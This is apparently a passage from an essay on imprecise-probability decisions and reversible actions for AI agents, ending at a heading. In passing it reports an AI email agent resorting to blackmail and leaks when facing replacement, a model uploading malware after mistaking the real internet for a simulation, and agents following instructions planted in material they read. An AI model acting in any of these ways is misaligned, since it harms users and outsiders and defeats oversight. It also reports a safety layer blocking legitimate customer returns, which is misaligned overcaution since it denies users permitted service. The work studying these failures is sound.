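| Plan | Mrs. Black (*q* = 1) | Even split (*q* = 0.5) | Mr. White (*q* = 0) |
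|---|---|---|---|
| Bet whichever urn it is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bet only if it is X | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bet only if it is Y | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Never bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Mrs. Black could decide alone after learning the urn, she would bet only on X and expect 1.5, so she would want to learn. Mr. White would also want to learn if he could decide alone, because he could then bet only on Y. But the committee must be unanimous, and both know that after learning the urn they would disagree and not bet, so they both vote against learning. Good's theorem assumes that the model used to value the information is also used to choose the action, but under the unanimity rule no single model determines the action.

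### Why the range widens

The probability was 0.5 because the coin gave each urn an equal chance. If X has more black marbles than average, Y has correspondingly fewer, so the unknown division cancels out. Once the agent knows which urn was chosen, the division no longer cancels out.

In a medical example from Gong and Meng's *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017), two patients enter a trial in which one, chosen at random, will receive treatment I and the other treatment II. Before the assignment, the chance that the first patient will improve more than the second is 1/2 by symmetry. After the assignment, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows how the first patient on one treatment compares with the second patient on the other. In each of the paper's examples, the model leaves out a relationship that the agent would need to interpret what it learns.

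Before it probes, an agent can therefore check whether a finding would raise the event's probability under some models and lower it under others. The range can't widen at both ends otherwise. Learning that the urn is X raises the probability for Mrs. Black and lowers it for Mr. White. The owner's answer in the storage example doesn't move the probability in opposite directions, because "nobody uses these files" means the same thing under both models. Dilation is more likely when a test's results mean different things under different models, which can easily happen with a new or poorly calibrated test.

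One could try to prevent dilation by updating differently. The standard method applies Bayes' rule to each model in the set separately. Gong and Meng compare it with two alternatives, Dempster's rule and the Geometric rule, and show that the alternatives can contradict each other about dilation. They argue that choosing between such rules takes judgment, since each makes its own assumptions about the missing information. Bradley and Steele keep the standard method and don't consider dilation a good reason to abandon it. Eva and Stern argue in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion occur under a much broader class of theories, so giving up sets of probabilities might not remove the problem either.

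### Permitting ignorance without requiring it

Bradley and Steele's own solution is to replace the worst-case rule with maximality. Once an agent has learned the urn, maximality permits both betting and not betting, because neither is better than the other under every model. The agent therefore can't predict beforehand what it will do after learning, so learning has several possible values under each model. For Mrs. Black, these are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5, the four values in her column. If avoiding the information costs *δ*, not learning is worth 1 − *δ*.

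When options have several possible values, Bradley and Steele count one option as beaten by another only if, under every model, its highest possible value is below the other's lowest. Neither learning nor paying a small amount to avoid learning is beaten under this test, so maximality permits both.

Maximality, which rules out an action only if another is better under every model, always permits learning free information. After each finding, the action that is best under a given model can't be worse than another action under every model, so it remains permitted. One possible value of learning under that model is therefore the value of taking its best action after every finding. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning. Not learning therefore can't beat learning under that model, and the same is true of all the others.

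Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for model sets does better than maximality. The worst-case rule ranks every pair of options, but it violates independence, the axiom about mixing gambles that Bewley keeps. Rules that violate independence sometimes require an agent to pay to avoid information. Maximality only permits such payments, because it leaves some options unranked. Bradley and Steele therefore weaken the principle that rational agents never pay to avoid free evidence, and require only that avoiding it is never the sole permitted choice.

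This protection is weak, because in the urn example their version of maximality permits the agent to pay anything up to 1.5 to avoid learning. An agent that paid 1.4 and then bet would expect to lose 0.4 under every model, although it could have learned about the urn for free, never bet, and lost nothing. Maximality permits the payment because learning might lead to a plan that Mrs. Black values at −0.5.

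Bradley and Steele's result also depends on the agent not knowing how it will choose among permitted options. If the agent always defaults to not betting, learning is worth exactly 0 under every model, and paying less than 1 to avoid learning is better. So the result doesn't extend to an agent that combines maximality with this fixed default.

### Committing to a plan

The agent could avoid the problem by deciding what it will do before it learns which urn it has, and then keeping to that decision. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the sirens, whose song makes sailors throw themselves into the sea, so he has his crew tie him to the mast to stop him from acting on what he hears. Bradley and Steele use the story to explain sophisticated choice, in which an agent predicts its later choices and treats them as facts outside its control. If Odysseus couldn't be tied up, he would do better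 to block his ears, and a sophisticated agent that can't bind itself to a decision would likewise do better not to learn which urn it has.

Ye defends commitment, which philosophers call resolute choice. Ye starts from the idea that information gives an agent more plans to choose from. Somebody who can't check the weather forecast can plan either to take an umbrella or to leave it at home. Somebody who can check it can also plan to take the umbrella only if the forecast is for rain, or only if it isn't. The two original plans are still available, since the person can ignore the forecast. An agent that follows whichever plan looked best beforehand can't lose by having more plans.

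The same reasoning applies to a choice between two sources of information. Suppose one forecast is right 90% of the time and another 80%. A person with the better forecast can reproduce the results of following the worse one by adding noise, taking the umbrella with probability 7/8 after a forecast of rain and 1/8 otherwise. On rainy days they would then take it with probability 0.9 × 7/8 + 0.1 × 1/8 = 0.8, as they would if they followed the worse forecast. So the better forecast allows every pattern of behaviour that the worse one does. This argument requires only that the agent ranks plans in advance and keeps to the best one, not that it maximises expected value under a single model.

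In the urn example, the worst-case rule ranks betting on either urn highest, because its lowest value is 1. The unanimity rule selects the same plan, because it is the only one in the table that beats never betting under every model. An agent committed to this plan will bet whichever urn it finds, so the information is worth nothing to it, and it has no reason to pay to learn the urn or to avoid learning it.

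Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should keep such a commitment. Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Mark Machina hold that a rational person treats a series of choices as one problem and carries out the plan that was best at the start. Patrick Maher and Teddy Seidenfeld hold that an agent should treat each new choice as if it were the first, regardless of earlier plans. On their view, an agent that has learned the urn is X faces a bet that could be worth −1, and its earlier plan to accept the bet is no reason to do so.

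The urn example supports committing to the bet. Betting blind and betting after learning which urn was selected have the same consequences, because the coin selects the same urn and somebody draws the same marble either way. An agent willing to bet blind already accepts the risk each urn carries. If it refuses the bet after learning the urn, it gives up 1 under every model only to avoid knowingly taking a risk it would have taken unknowingly.

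The case is less clear if the agent may learn something its plan didn't allow for, such as that the urn contains a marble of a third colour. Good reasons for keeping a plan after expected findings don't extend to findings nobody considered. The commitment also has to be credible. Like the executive who sets a deadline for a drug trial, the agent will want to break its plan when the time comes. If it expects to do so, it is in the same position as an agent that can't commit itself.

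### Deferring to a better-informed self

Dilation is strange partly because the agent can foresee it. Under a widely discussed principle called Reflection, an agent with a single model that knows it will assign a probability of 0.7 to rain once it is informed should assign 0.7 now. The urn agent knows that its range for black will be 0 to 1 after it learns which urn it has, whichever urn that is. A direct extension of Reflection to model sets would require it to adopt that range immediately, even though it knows that the coin is fair and the colours are balanced overall.

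Das (2023) traces the conflict between valuing free evidence and having several models to what Das calls unreflective inquiry, in which the way an agent updates violates a weak reflection principle. Norms that apply to each choice separately can then make it irrational to gather free evidence, so Das proposes a norm for choices over time. Ye notes that this protects only agents who follow the decision rule Das recommends. To help the urn agent, such a rule would have to let the agent's earlier approval of the bet influence what it does after learning which urn it is. Those who think only present evidence should count would then object to the rule much as they object to commitment.

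Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, keeps the idea that agents should trust their better-informed selves but redefines trust. An agent finds a gamble desirable if its expected value is positive under every model in the agent's set. Under Molinari's principle, Strong Total Trust, an agent defers to an expert if, supposing the expert finds a gamble desirable, the agent does too. Molinari proves that an agent with a model set defers to its informed self in this sense if every model gives every possibility a positive probability. The proof doesn't depend on any theory of how the agent makes a series of choices.

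However, this guarantee does not help with the bet on black, because the informed self has no verdict for the agent to defer to. It never finds the bet desirable, since the bet is worth −1 under some models, and it never finds refusing the bet desirable either. Molinari accepts that agents with model sets may still pay to avoid free evidence, and claims only that they value evidence in a weaker sense.

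Molinari's theorem nevertheless suggests a practical remedy for inertia. It has an equivalent form for choices between two options: the agent should be at least as happy with "take option A unless my informed self firmly prefers B" as with option A itself. This describes an agent whose default after learning is whatever it would have chosen without learning. Let *b* be that earlier choice, and suppose the agent switches to another action *a*ₖ after finding *E*ₖ only if *a*ₖ is then better under every model. The gain from learning under any model *P* is

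$$\sum_{k:\ \text{agent switches}} P(E_k)\,\bigl[V_P(a_k \mid E_k) - V_P(b \mid E_k)\bigr] \ \ge\ 0,$$

because every term in the sum is positive. Free information can then never make the agent worse off in expectation under any model, however many actions it has to choose from.

In the urn example, the earlier choice is to bet. After learning that the urn is X, the agent would stop betting only if stopping were better under every model. It isn't, so the agent bets and its expected value remains 1. The strictest version of Bewley's theory already works like this, because inertia there means keeping to the behaviour the agent had planned. The unanimity agent paid to avoid learning the urn only because its default went back to not betting once it had learned it.

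The drawback of keeping the earlier choice as the default is that the agent may continue with an action that now looks harmful under some models, which many people would want the unanimity rule to prevent. The formula shows that keeping this default is, on average, no worse than acting without the information, but not that acting without the information was a good idea.

### How much information is worth when the models disagree

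An agent that has to pay for information needs to know how much it is worth. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, distinguishes two quantities that analysts may confuse. One is the value of the information under a stated rule, such as the worst-case rule. If *Z* is the information and a plan *δ* assigns an action to each possible result, this is

$$\max_\delta \min_P E_P[u(\delta(Z))] \;-\; \max_a \min_P E_P[u(a)].$$

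The other is a range. The analyst calculates the ordinary value of information under each model, as if that model were the only one, and reports the lowest and highest results.

In the storage example, with *p* the chance that the files are unused, a conclusive answer is worth 4 under each of the two original models. If the model set also contains every value of *p* between 0.4 and 0.9, the answer's value ranges from 4 to 8. The peak is at *p* = 0.8, where deleting the files and leaving them alone are equally good, so the agent has the most to gain from an answer. Iskandar proves that the value of conclusive information is always lowest at one of the extreme models but may be highest at a mixture of them. An analyst who checked only the two original models would get the minimum right but put the maximum at 4 instead of 8.

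The value of information under the worst-case rule can fall outside the range of its values under the individual models. Iskandar's example has two possible states and two strategies, each of which gains 1 in a different state and loses 1 in the other. The model set contains every possible probability for the states. Under any one model, learning the state is worth between 0 and 1. Under the worst-case rule it is worth 2, because the agent is sure of 1 if it learns the state, and without learning it either strategy could be worth as little as −1. The worst-case value is larger because the rule judges each strategy by the model least favourable to it, and no single model is the worst for both. The excess disappears if the agent can choose a strategy by tossing a coin, since this guarantees an expected value of 0 without any information, so the information is worth 1.

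Iskandar also proves that the value of information under the worst-case rule is never negative if the agent can choose a plan that ignores the information. Such a plan takes the same action whatever the result, so its lowest expected value is the same as if the agent took that action without the information. The best plan therefore can't be worse than the best uninformed action. If the agent has to respond to the result, the value can be negative. Suppose acting gains 1 if a signal matches a hidden fact and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under one model they always match, and under another they never do. Doing nothing is worth 0. An agent that has to act after one signal and do nothing after the other could lose 0.5 on average, so the signal is worth −0.5 to it.

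The value of learning the urn ranges across models from 0, for the member who believes in an even split, to 0.5, for Mrs. Black and Mr. White. Under the worst-case rule, it is 0 for an agent that commits to a plan in advance and −1 for an agent that decides again after learning. The second agent could ignore what it learns and still take the bet, but it won't. Iskandar argues that the value can't be negative when analysts are deciding which research to fund, because they are always free not to act on inconclusive results, but this freedom protects them only if they will use it as their original plan required.

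Iskandar illustrates the range with a published model of chemotherapy side effects, which compares standard care with a treatment that reduces the number of patients who need hospital care. Three estimates of the treatment's effect, two of the baseline risk and two of hospital mortality give twelve models, and the set also includes their mixtures. Under the reference model, the treatment is better by about £150 per patient and perfect information is worth about £329 per patient. Across the set, the value of perfect information runs from about £84 to about £514, and under the worst-case rule it is about £189.

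The models disagree about which option is better for patients, but under all of them perfect information would be worth buying at £50 per patient and not at £800. At £250 they disagree about whether it is worth buying, although an analyst using only the reference model would conclude that it was clearly worthwhile. An agent that acts only when all its models agree could therefore approve research at £50 per patient even though the models disagree about the treatment.

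The £84 figure is a safe minimum for such an agent because perfect information settles which option is better under every model. Whichever option the agent would have used without the information, it would gain at least £84 per patient on average. Real studies are less conclusive, which makes the range harder to interpret. Each figure assumes that the agent will use only the corresponding model to decide how to respond to the results. If the models still disagree after the results, an agent that returns to a fixed default could gain less than the lowest figure in the range.

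## The case for the option that is easiest to undo

An agent that must act without waiting may still be able to choose an action it can undo, as the storage agent does when it archives the files instead of deleting them. The argument for this default is that a mistake the agent can correct does less harm than one it can't. The models may disagree about whether anyone uses the files but still agree that the files can be restored from the archive. The agent can then compare its options by how easy they are to undo, without deciding which model is right about the files.

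Suppose an action gains *g* if it turns out to be right. If it turns out to be wrong, it does harm *h* before anyone notices, and undoing it costs *c*. If *p* is the probability that the action is right, it beats doing nothing, which is worth 0, when

$$p\,g > (1-p)(h+c), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{h+c}{g+h+c}.$$

In the storage example, archiving needs *p* above 0.2 and deletion needs *p* above 0.8. When an action is easier to undo, a model can assign a lower *p* and still support it. The formula assumes that somebody notices the mistake and that the undo works, but either assumption can be wrong.

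### Flexible positions and correctable technologies

Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy made the economic version of this argument in *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984). Roughly, one position is more flexible than another if, for any given switching cost, it lets you move to more positions later. Cash is more flexible than a specialised machine because someone with cash can buy the machine later, while someone with the machine would have to sell it at a loss. They show that the more an agent expects to learn, the more reason it has to choose the flexible position.

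The reasoning is the same as for option value, but the ranking depends on what each position leads to, which an agent can often work out without knowing how likely each outcome is. Some positions can't be ranked against each other. If two jobs in different cities each lead to employers that the other doesn't, neither job is more flexible.

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) applies similar reasoning to technologies whose effects nobody can forecast. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, so he recommended choosing technologies that people can still correct after they find a mistake. For example, a power company unsure of future demand has a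 reason to build several small stations instead of one large one, because it can stop building if demand falls short.

Collingridge's standard covers detection as well as repair, because people can correct a mistake only if they discover it while the remedy still works. An archive that deletes its contents after 30 days protects only the files whose loss somebody notices within 30 days.

### Restoration, compensation and reachable options

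People use "reversible" in three senses. It can mean that the agent can restore the earlier state, as when it moves a file back to its folder. It can mean that the agent can compensate for the harm, as when a traveller cancels a flight and recovers most of the fare. Or it can mean that the same future options remain available. A gardener who breaks a ladder and buys another hasn't restored the old ladder, but can still prune every tree.

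An action can be reversible in one sense and not in another. If the storage agent restores a file the day after an audit, the file is back, but the chance to show it to the auditor has passed. A moving company that loses a family's photographs can compensate the family but can't bring the photographs back.

Compensation also raises the question of who has to be satisfied. If the agent emails a false accusation about an employee and then sends a correction, its user may consider the matter closed even though the employee may not.

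### Measuring the options an action removes

In the late 2010s, researchers tried to build reversibility into reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward for one task gives the agent no reason to avoid breaking things the reward doesn't cover. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed subtracting a penalty from the reward for every state of the world the agent has made harder to reach.

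Let *R*(*x*; *y*) measure how easily the agent can get from state *x* to state *y*. It equals 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and *γⁿ* if the quickest route takes *n* certain steps, where *γ* is a discount factor such as 0.9. If the agent's action leads to state *s*, and doing nothing would have led to *s*′, the penalty is

$$d(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{y \in S} \max\bigl(R(s'; y) - R(s; y),\, 0\bigr),$$

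where *S* is the set of all states. The maximum with 0 means that the agent pays for options it removes and gets no credit for options it adds.

Suppose the files can be in three states and each possible change takes one step. Nothing brings deleted files back.

| Starting from | Reach "live" | Reach "archived" | Reach "deleted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Archived | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
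| Deleted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If doing nothing leaves the files live, archiving makes only the live state harder to reach, so its penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. Deletion removes access to both other states, so its penalty is 1.9/3, or about 0.63. An agent whose reward counts only freed space might earn 10 for deletion and 8 for archiving. If it subtracts *β* times the penalty, it prefers archiving once *β* exceeds about 3.3. The calculation doesn't use the chance that somebody uses the files, so two models with different estimates of that chance can still produce the same penalty.

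The result depends on what happens by default. If a scheduled purge is about to delete the files, doing nothing leads to the deleted state. Deleting them then has a penalty of 0, and archiving them has a penalty of 0.03 because it puts the deleted state one step away. The measure therefore counts saving the files as a larger side effect than deleting them.

Krakovna and colleagues examined several baselines because the obvious ones caused odd behaviour. An agent that compares the present with the starting state has a reason to prevent changes that would have happened anyway, such as a person eating their lunch. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt for a reward, then put it back so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. Their stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that step only, which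 removes the incentive to put the vase back.

The formula also gives every state equal weight, so losing the only copy of a contract could count for no more than losing a temporary file. In *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2020), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli later proposed instead penalising changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Krakovna and colleagues proposed a similar method in 2020, which rewards the agent for remaining able to do possible future tasks. Somebody still has to choose the goals or tasks, and that choice determines which losses count.

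### Learning how to get back

In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues tried to measure directly how well an agent can restore its starting conditions. A robot learning by trial and error usually needs a person to put everything back after a failed attempt. Their agent learns two policies at once, one for doing the task and another for returning to the starting position. It also learns to estimate how well the second policy will do from any situation. The agent checks this estimate before each step of the task, and if it is below a threshold, the agent abandons the attempt and goes back.

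The agent keeps several such estimates because any of them may be wrong, and Eysenbach and colleagues describe different ways to combine them. An optimistic agent continues by default and turns back only if every estimate is below the threshold. A pessimistic agent turns back if any estimate is below the threshold. This is close to the unanimity rule with turning back as the default, since the agent continues only if every estimate allows it.

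In simulations, the method greatly reduced how often a person had to intervene, but some intervention was still needed. The agent learns which situations it can return from partly by getting stuck in some of them, and learning this way doesn't help if the first failure is the one that matters.

Reinforcement learning has since produced other ways to estimate reversibility. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces two methods published in 2021 back to reset policies. Grinsztajn and colleagues trained a system to guess which of two observations came first. An obvious order suggests that the change is irreversible, as with a whole glass and a broken one. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained a separate estimator of risk, and a recovery policy takes control when the estimated risk is high.

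### Sorting the actions of software agents

Agents built on language models act through software tools, such as a command that writes a file or sends an email. People can often tell in advance what a tool does, so recent work sorts tools into classes instead of training an agent to discover what it can undo.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, consider a user who changes their mind while an agent is working. They use four classes:

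- Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- Compensable actions have no inverse but do have an acceptable remedy, such as a correction sent after a mistaken email.
- Irreversible actions have no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

The classes follow a method from database research called a saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed in 1987. A saga breaks a long transaction into steps and pairs each step with another that compensates for it.

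"Idempotent" is a poor name for the first class. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, which is also true of deleting a file.

The paper's main proposition describes what happens when a new instruction conflicts with something the agent has already done. If the action changed nothing, there is nothing to undo. If it was reversible, the agent runs the inverse. If it was compensable, the agent can't avoid the losses involved in the remedy, and if it was irreversible, the agent can't fully satisfy the new instruction. This follows from the definitions, so the proposition is only as reliable as the labels on the tools. Better tools and postponing irreversible steps can reduce these losses, but a better planner can't reduce them after the fact.

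Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio *ρ*, the share of a task's tools in the first two classes. They infer that if an agent takes *n* steps, the expected number with unavoidable costs is at least (1 − *ρ*)*n*. This holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. Suppose the storage agent has four tools, for listing files, archiving them, emailing the owner and deleting them, so that *ρ* is 1/2. If it lists files 19 times and emails the owner once, only one of its 20 steps might carry an unavoidable cost, but the formula gives 10.

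Their algorithm finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instruction, keeps the work before that action, undoes or compensates for what it can after it, and replans the rest. In 1,008 simulated runs with the language model DeepSeek-V3, another model scored the results from 1 to 5. The algorithm averaged 3.07, and undoing everything and starting again averaged 3.17, a difference that was not statistically significant. Starting again discarded about 11 completed steps per run, compared with fewer than one for the algorithm.

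An agent that added the new instruction to its task and undid nothing scored 2.78, so the gain from undoing was modest. With a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, the gain shrank to 0.03. These experiments used simulated tools with known labels, so they did not test how hard it is to find out whether an undo works.

### Searching for an inverse before acting

Kang and colleagues' system, POLAR, looks for a way to undo an agent's action before allowing it. A person first writes down how each tool relates to the others, for example that cancelling a booking compensates for making it, with a certain loss. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these relations for a sequence that would undo it and checks some conditions against the current state of the database.

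Each step of the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse gets the weight that the person assigned to it, up to 1. An inverse that works only within a limit gets its weight if the limit holds, and 0 otherwise. Compensation gets less, depending on the loss. Steps that consume something for good or affect the outside world get 0. The score of the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

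$$\phi(\pi) = \min_{u \in \pi} \phi(u).$$

POLAR blocks the action if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. A sequence with steps at 1, 0.99 and 0.855 scores 0.855, the minimum, and passes. Adding one step that affects the outside world lowers the score to 0. A drawback of taking the minimum is that 50 compensated steps at 0.855 score the same as one, although 50 cancellation fees may add up to a serious loss.

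Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, with six language models. Average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 combinations of task type and model. On the airline tasks, four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 and the two strongest got worse. On the shop tasks, five of the six models got worse, one by 0.24. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges there, which customers can legitimately ask for.

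It isn't clear that the search for inverses produced the gains. In a separate airline test, Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses. None of the airline's tools had one, so the system blocked almost every action that would have changed something. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so blocking nearly all changes did about as well as searching for inverses. Task reward also doesn't measure how much harm the system prevented, and the study had no independent labels for which blocked actions were harmful.

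### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classified 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software. They treated exact restoration as possible only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or user has the authority to write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state.

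| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The three conditions above hold | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 3.4% |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 7.3% |
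| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act autonomously | 21.5% |

Most of the tools only read information. Of the 203 that do more, 115 are in R4. These figures count the available tools and don't measure how often agents use them to take irreversible actions.

The class can depend on how the agent uses a tool, so the registry includes rules that lower the class for narrowly defined uses. The system assigns R4 to any tool it doesn't recognise. In all 738 checks, the software assigned the class that its rules specify. Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the result shows that the software works as written but not whether the rules are right.

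The evidence on that point is weaker. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving AI-proposed ratings in batches. The ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were stricter for 67, and were more lenient for six. A coauthor's AI-assisted review isn't an independent check, and Waghmare and Sufi don't present it as one.

Most of the disagreements are in the middle classes. The review matched the registry on 58 of the 68 rated tools in R0 and R4, but on only 17 of the 80 in R1, R2 and R3. Of the 31 tools classed as restorable in the registry, the review kept only one in that class. People (or a person and an AI system) may easily agree that a search changes nothing and that a payment is final. But an agent choosing the option that is easiest to undo often has to compare actions between those extremes, where the review and the registry mostly disagreed.

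### Approval requests and attacks

Waghmare and Sufi then applied their system to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, somebody had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those. Their system would have required approval before all 29 actions. A simple rule requiring approval before every write action would have caught 18.

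The extra 11 cases all came from one feature. After the agent has read any data, the system treats a later web request as irreversible unless its destination is on an approved list, because the request could carry the data to an outsider. When Waghmare and Sufi treated web requests as ordinary reading, the system caught the same number of cases as the simple rule, so the finer distinctions among actions an agent can undo contributed nothing to its advantage.

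The system also didn't reduce the number of approval requests. It would have made 1,904 across the 1,209 ordinary runs, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. It would have made 13 more requests in tasks involving the messaging service Slack and four fewer in office tasks. Recognising harmless changes can reduce interruptions only if the agent makes many changes that count as restorable, and here it made few.

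Saving a copy before a change can make more changes restorable. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for this. Saving copies would have removed 15 approval requests, and the system would still have stopped all 29 identified attack actions. However, 14 of those requests were in runs where someone had planted instructions to misuse the agent, and only one was in an ordinary run.

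These figures come from replaying old runs with a single model. Nobody approved or refused anything, so the agent never had to respond to a refusal. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not claim that the system reduces harm in real use.

### Restoring a file can erase later work

The same study tested whether particular undo procedures work. In the file tests, an agent edited a file, another writer sometimes edited it afterwards, and the researchers then tried three ways of removing the agent's change.

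| After the agent's edit | Restore the saved copy | Restore only if nothing else has changed | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | Works | Works | Works |
| Later edit to another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

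Restoring the saved copy always brought back the original file, so a test that checked only for that would have passed every time, even when the restore destroyed a colleague's work. The cautious methods protected that work, but they left the agent's mistake in place when they couldn't separate its edit from the colleague's. An edit that the agent can easily undo at first may become impossible to undo cleanly once someone else has changed the file.

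A database test had the same result. After an agent created a table and somebody else added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its starting state and erased the new row. In another test, deleting the table left behind an empty internal table, so the deletion compensated for the original change without exactly restoring the database. The usual rollback command could not undo a change that the database had already committed, but the researchers could still reverse it if they had saved the old value.

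The registry lists committing a change in Git, a system that records versions of software, as restorable. The documented undo worked in the ordinary case, but when the agent committed in the middle of merging two versions, it brought back the files and lost the record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the current version and left the agent's.

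Even closing a browser tab can't be classed as always reversible or always irreversible. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari didn't. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a richer editor. The browser versions and test methods differed, so the choice of browser may not explain the different results. Still, they show that the name of an action isn't enough to determine whether the agent can undo it.

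These tests all used small invented examples, and the later edits were made one at a time. They show that recovery can fail in particular cases, but not how often it fails in ordinary work.

### Disclosure and the harm of keeping copies

Disclosure is the clearest limit on undoing things. An agent can delete a public message, but the harm lies in what readers now know, which a backup can't undo. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put intentional disclosure in R4 and don't allow anyone to lower its class. They treat incidental notifications more leniently, classifying them by the change that caused them, so an edit can count as restorable even if a hundred people received an email about it.

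Disclosure also complicates the storage example. Suppose the old files contain customers' medical records that the company no longer needs. Deleting them is irreversible, while archiving them allows the company to delete them later. But archiving also increases the risk that a thief will copy the records, which nobody can undo. Archiving is better under a model that predicts somebody will need the files, and deletion is better under one that predicts a break-in. The agent again faces the kind of disagreement it was trying to avoid, and ranking the options by ease of undoing can't settle it without some view of which loss would be worse.

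Keeping an action reversible may require storage, duplicate systems or a weaker version of the action. A removable splint is easier to undo than surgery, but some fractures need surgery. In those cases, choosing the splint delays treatment, and the delay can cause irreversible harm.

### Developers' written rules

Some of these concerns also appear in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, a document published in January 2026 that describes how the company's models should behave. It includes the line "we do need to avoid irrecoverable mistakes," which refers to humanity's transition to powerful AI, not to an agent's use of tools. The same concern leads Anthropic to ask its models not to undermine people's ability to oversee and correct them, because training may leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views. Here the model itself has to stay correctable, much as Collingridge wanted technologies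 to stay correctable after people had adopted them.

Anthropic generally prefers good judgment to strict rules. It thinks rules make the most sense in certain cases, including when errors are severe enough that predictability becomes critical. Errors in irreversible actions are often that severe, which is an argument for firm limits on such actions even in a system that mostly relies on judgment.

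OpenAI's guidance is closer to everyday work. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) advises reducing the impact of mistakes by "controlling side effects" and staying within bounds. It also tells the assistant to consider which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent" and to ask questions where appropriate. An action is sensitive in this way if plausible models of what the user wants disagree about it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details "while carefully controlling real-world side effects."

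These instructions leave the model to judge which effects matter and whether it can undo them. Some evidence suggests that training on such documents changes behaviour. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a specification adapted from Anthropic's constitution. In one set of tests where an email agent faces replacement, the rate of unethical actions fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Those tests involve blackmail, leaks and letting a person die, so they don't measure whether the model became better at judging what it can undo.

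A model can misjudge whether its actions can be undone. Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 model mistook the real internet for a simulated one and uploaded malware to a public software library. The researchers could have reset a simulation, but taking the malware down, which somebody did within an hour, didn't remove it from any computer that had already installed it. At the event where this case was discussed, Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, said he couldn't claim Claude follows its constitution all of the time.

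### When the models dispute whether an action is reversible

The Mythos case shows a weakness in the original argument. Whether an action can be undone is a prediction, so plausible models that disagree about value can disagree about reversibility too. The original argument assumes that they agree on it.

Let *f* be the chance that the storage agent can't restore an archived file when somebody needs it, either because the archive fails or because nobody notices in time. The loss is then 40 instead of 2. Under model 2, where the chance that the files are unused is 0.4, archiving is worth

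$$0.4 \times 8 - 0.6\,\bigl[2(1-f) + 40f\bigr] = 2 - 22.8f.$$

This falls below 0 once *f* exceeds about 9%. Under model 1, archiving is worth 7 − 3.8*f*, which is positive for any *f*. So if the model set includes one model that is pessimistic about both the files and the archive, the unanimity rule prevents the agent from archiving the files. Deletion is better than archiving only if the archive is much less reliable, with *f* above about 53% under model 1 and about 96% under model 2.

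A designer can treat every doubtful action as irreversible, as Waghmare and Sufi do with tools their system doesn't recognise. This protects against false confidence but sends more decisions back to the default, and POLAR's results in the shop suggest how much useful work that can prevent. A designer who accepts a tool's own description risks false confidence instead. Waghmare and Sufi compared their registry's labels with the hints developers attach to their tools and found that they differed for 118 of 481 tools. For 20 tools, relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the labels required, and for 41 it would have added one that the labels didn't require.

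Disputes about recovery have an advantage over disputes about value because the agent can often test its answer before anything is at stake. It can archive a copy of one unimportant file, restore it, and check that the restored file is identical and that other people's changes survive. If the test succeeds, the estimate of *f* should fall even under the pessimistic model. The test gives much less evidence about whether somebody will notice a missing file before the archive expires, and none about whether an outsider has already copied the file.

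## The case for asking a person

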